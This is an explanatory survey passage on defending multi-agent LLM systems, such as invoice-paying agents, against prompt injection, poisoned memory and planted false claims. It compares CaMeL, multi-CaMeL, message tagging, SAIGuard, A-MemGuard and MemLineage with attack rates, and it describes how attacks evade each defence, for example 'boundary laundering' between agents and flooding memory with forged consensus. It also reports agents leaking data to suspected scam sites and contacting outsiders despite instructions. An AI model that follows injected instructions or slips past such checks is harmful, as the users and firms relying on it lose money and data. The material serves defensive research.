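Permission limits work even when an agent has been fooled. A payment tool might pay only known accounts, or a network filter might let agents contact only approved sites. OpenClaw's default settings block agents from fetching private and internal addresses but allow any public one. The main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* depended on this public access to reach the attacker's server. A list of approved sites would remove that route, as would asking the user before the first upload to a new site.

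Rewording an attack doesn't get it past a limit on an agent's actions, so an adaptive attacker has to use actions the agent is permitted to take. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email and can still leak data in a plausible-looking message. The AgentWorm experiments showed that limits on harmful actions don't necessarily stop an infection from spreading. These limits also require someone to approve each legitimate exception, such as a new supplier.

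### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, controls how information moves as an agent works. It uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request but no outside content, and writes a plan as a short program. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages and extracts values such as names and amounts, but it has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and can check every tool call against a security policy before making it.

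A planted instruction can therefore reach the quarantined model without adding a step to the plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the instruction can only alter the value of a variable. This can still do harm if the variable holds the account number for a payment, so CaMeL also needs policies about which values a tool may use.

Even when every agent has its own CaMeL, a planted instruction can still pass from one agent to another. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The instruction changed neither that agent's plan nor the orchestrator's. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to a notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification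 agent messaged Julie and also emailed the data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They also prove that if users can ask agents to use any of their tools and pass on the results, the problem is general. Under that condition, any hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data has some request that lets the data change another agent's plan.

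Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each handoff into a written instruction, which cannot contain anything derived from a tool's output, and outside values, which travel separately with their origin attached. The receiving agent's privileged model never sees those values. Across the five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individual CaMeLs had crossed between agents in this way.

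CaMeL can substantially reduce agents' task success. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that using CaMeL in each agent lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the total loss was about 14 points. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to write the whole plan before seeing any data. If a database unexpectedly lacked the requested dates, for instance, the agent couldn't add a step to look elsewhere. By contrast, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on the original AgentDojo as comparable to that of undefended agents.

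This design gives adaptive attackers less room because they can't get their text into the plan by wording it better. But if the plan is to pay urgent invoices today and others on Friday, an attacker can still influence when an invoice is paid by marking it as urgent. CaMeL's interpreter can also leave a value labelled as trusted when untrusted text indirectly determined it, and multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found such flaws while developing a formally verified alternative. It also found that some classes of tasks require developers to relax the defence, though its language makes them mark each exception.

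The guarantee covers only systems where each agent has one parent and takes requests from it. Extending it to agents that share a board or message one another freely is still an open problem.

### Checking messages between agents

An early proposal was to put the sending agent's name in front of every message, so that the next agent could tell it from the user's instructions. When Lee and Tiwari tried this, it cut the success of their self-copying prompt by only 5%, because a model can still follow instructions in a message that is labelled as coming from another agent.

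The tag worked much better alongside other defences. Adding an instruction never to modify the user's request reduced attack success to 3%. Marking other agents' text with a special symbol as well as the tag stopped every attack. The symbol alone had also stopped every attack at first, but after Lee and Tiwari adapted the attack to neutralise it, 76% of attempts succeeded. They wrote all their attacks by hand for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and they warn that automated attacks could get past tagging. The tag adds only a few words to each message, but it names the latest sender, not the original source. In the invoice firm, the payer would see only that the account number came from the bookkeeper.

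Other defences look for suspicious patterns across the network of agents. *G-Safeguard* (2025) trains a detector on labelled examples of normal and attacked runs, and the detector also worked on larger groups without retraining. It identifies harmful agents from their outputs and then isolates them, so an agent may already have leaked a password before it is caught. Isolating an agent also stops its useful work, which is especially disruptive if it coordinates the others.

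Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, check messages before delivery instead. SAIGuard represents each agent's role, memory, tools and history as numbers, adds the new message to its recipient, and uses a small neural network to estimate how the effect would spread. Another network, trained only on clean runs, tries to reconstruct the result. It does this poorly for unfamiliar patterns, so a large error suggests an attack. The alarm threshold is

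$$\tau = m + k \times 1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}$$

where $m$ is the median error on clean runs, MAD is the typical distance from that median, and $k$ sets the sensitivity. With a low $k$, SAIGuard flags too many harmless messages, and with a high one it misses attacks. It worked steadily for values between 2 and 4. When SAIGuard flags a message from outside, it blocks it. If an attacker has tampered with a message between two honest agents, it asks the sender to write the message again, so both agents can keep working.

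The table shows attack success in groups of eight agents, averaged over four topologies.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Malicious tool output | 54.1% | 18.1% | 9.6% |
| Poisoned memory | 51.2% | 39.7% | 3.4% |
| Altered messages between agents | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Average | 34.6% | 17.4% | 5.4% |

In groups of agents under attack, average task accuracy was 63.8% without a defence, 79.5% with G-Safeguard and 89.8% with SAIGuard. These figures don't show how much either defence would reduce task performance when there is no attack.

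SAIGuard outperforms G-Safeguard mainly on poisoned memory, and only slightly on prompt injection. Much of its detection may not depend on predicting how an attack spreads. When Shi and colleagues removed the simulation of spread, a combined score for catching attacks and avoiding false alarms fell only from 98.7% to 96.0% on the memory attack. The attacks came from existing datasets and methods, so the results don't show how SAIGuard would handle messages that an attacker had tuned to look normal. A fake invoice that looks ordinary might get through even without tuning.

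### Protecting and repairing memory

A defender can screen text before an agent saves it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a classifier that checks whether an instruction seems to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. An attacker could try to evade the classifier by making the text sound like the user's own preference. A false account number might get through without such rewording, since it isn't an instruction.

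A-MemGuard checks memories when the agent retrieves them. It has the agent reason from each memory separately and treats any line of reasoning that diverges from the rest as suspicious. It also saves the failures it detects as lessons for later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports that A-MemGuard stopped more than 95% of attacks and reduced throughput by about 15%.

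This approach relies on good memories outnumbering bad ones. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack called FARMA that floods the store with consistent forged entries until they form the consensus. A-MemGuard then fails because the genuine memories diverge from that consensus. The check also can't work if the agent retrieves only one relevant memory, which could easily happen with a supplier's new account number. *MemForm* (2026), which adapted A-MemGuard to quarantine suspicious records, skips the check in that case and doesn't count the record as safe.

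Another option is to have a separate model clean the memories an agent retrieves. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 for this, with instructions to remove manipulative or incoherent content. This adds a model call whenever the agent consults its memory, and a coherent lie is hard for the cleaning model to detect.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) defends memory by tracking provenance, so it doesn't depend on a majority. It signs each memory entry and records which earlier entries influenced it. If an untrusted email influences a note, and the note influences a plan, the plan is also untrusted and can't justify a sensitive action. MemLineage was the only one of three defences to reduce attack success to zero on all three memory attacks, and it added less than a millisecond per operation. The tests isolated the mechanism in a controlled program,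 so they don't show how well it works when a live agent rewrites its notes. The guarantee holds only while the recorded influence between entries stays above a threshold, so an attacker might try to spread a claim through many weak influences.

These records also help with cleanup, since defenders can use them to trace everything that came from a poisoned entry. Resetting one agent's memory leaves infected files and other agents' notes in place. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention or containment. In a proper test, researchers would repair the copied notes, revoke any access the attacker gained, and then check that the system was secure again.

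### Correcting false beliefs

Defences against planted instructions are designed to detect text meant to take control of an agent. They can miss a false statement such as "Norvik Paper has a new account number", because it changes where the money goes but not the task of the agent paying the invoices.

In experiments by Yu and colleagues, general precautions did little against invented claims. Labelling the original web pages as official barely helped, probably because those pages didn't mention the invented things and so couldn't contradict the claims.

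An independent source can contradict a false claim, as the refutations on the simulated web did. It must be a source the attacker didn't supply, such as the phone number in an old contract rather than the one on the new invoice. An adaptive attacker can plant several sources that agree, so searching for more articles is a weaker check than calling a known contact. Calling takes time, but a firm can limit it to risky changes, such as new bank details. If 4 of 200 monthly invoices contain new bank details, the other 196 need no call.

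Sending a correction to every agent worked best. It cut the share of false claims that all five honest agents accepted from 81.5% to 10.9%. On average, only about one agent in five still believed the remaining claims. If a decision needed several agents to agree, at least one would then usually object.

To correct a false claim, someone first has to discover that it is false and know who received it. The correction in the DeepSeek town never spread far enough. A channel that reaches everyone is also an attractive target, because an attacker could use it to send everyone a forged correction. The system therefore needs to authenticate corrections at least as carefully as it authenticates payments.

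### The fake invoice under two defences

Suppose the invoice firm adopts multi-CaMeL. Its owner asks the agents to pay today's invoices, and the privileged models write their plans before reading any mail. The quarantined model extracts €18,400 and the false account number from the email. Without a further policy, the payment goes through because the plan already included paying invoices.

The firm then adds a rule that account numbers may come only from its supplier register. The researcher called the false number current and the bookkeeper marked the record as checked, but the number still carries the label "from email" when it reaches the payer, so the interpreter blocks the payment.

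Alternatively, the firm keeps its original agents and requires a call to the supplier, on the number already on file, whenever an invoice contains new bank details. Norvik Paper says it hasn't changed banks, so the firm stops the payment. If the phones really are down, the firm delays the payment until it can reach the supplier.

| Case | Multi-CaMeL with the register rule | Call to the supplier |
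|---|---|---|
| False account number in an email | Blocked | Caught |
| Genuine change of bank | Also blocked until someone updates the register | Confirmed after a delay |
| Hidden command to email customer data to the attacker | Blocked, because the plan has no such step | Missed |
| False account number already in the register | Missed | Missed, unless someone called when the register changed |
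| Registered supplier bills for goods never ordered | Missed | Missed, because the bank details are correct |

The two defences work well together, since a call can settle whether to update the register. The last case needs a different check, such as matching each invoice to an order. This check would also have caught the original fraud, because the fake invoice had no order number.

### Safeguards outside the model or better models?

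The main argument for outside safeguards is that they still work when the model makes a mistake. Agents leaked data even to scam sites they suspected, and blocking the submission would not have depended on their judgement. In Emergence World 2, a hard limit stopped the Claude agents from contacting outsiders after instructions had failed. Multi-CaMeL brought GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model in its test, down to the same zero rate as GPT-5.5.

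The GPT-5.5 result is also good evidence that better training can improve security. The model resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on this benchmark adding CaMeL would have reduced the number of tasks it completed without any measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed, and participants in the public competition described earlier successfully attacked every model tested. Better models are useful even behind outside safeguards, because CaMeL reduces their task completion less and they can flag strange requests that no rule covers.

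How much the outside safeguard is worth depends on how often attacks would otherwise succeed. Suppose that a defence stops every attack but loses a share $c$ of tasks, each worth $v$. A share $q$ of tasks meets an attack, which would succeed with probability $a$ and cost $L$. The defence pays for itself if

$$q\,a\,L > c\,v$$

This estimate uses the 14-point loss for the strongest models and assumes that a task is worth €5 and that one task in 1,000 meets an attack. If attacks succeed 1.5% of the time, as they did against Fable 5, the defence is worthwhile only when a successful attack costs more than about €47,000. If adaptive attackers succeed half the time, the threshold falls to €1,400. The €18,400 invoice lies between the two, so the decision depends on how skilled the firm expects its attackers to be. The firm can also reduce the cost of the defence by applying the strict controls only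 to work that ends in a payment.
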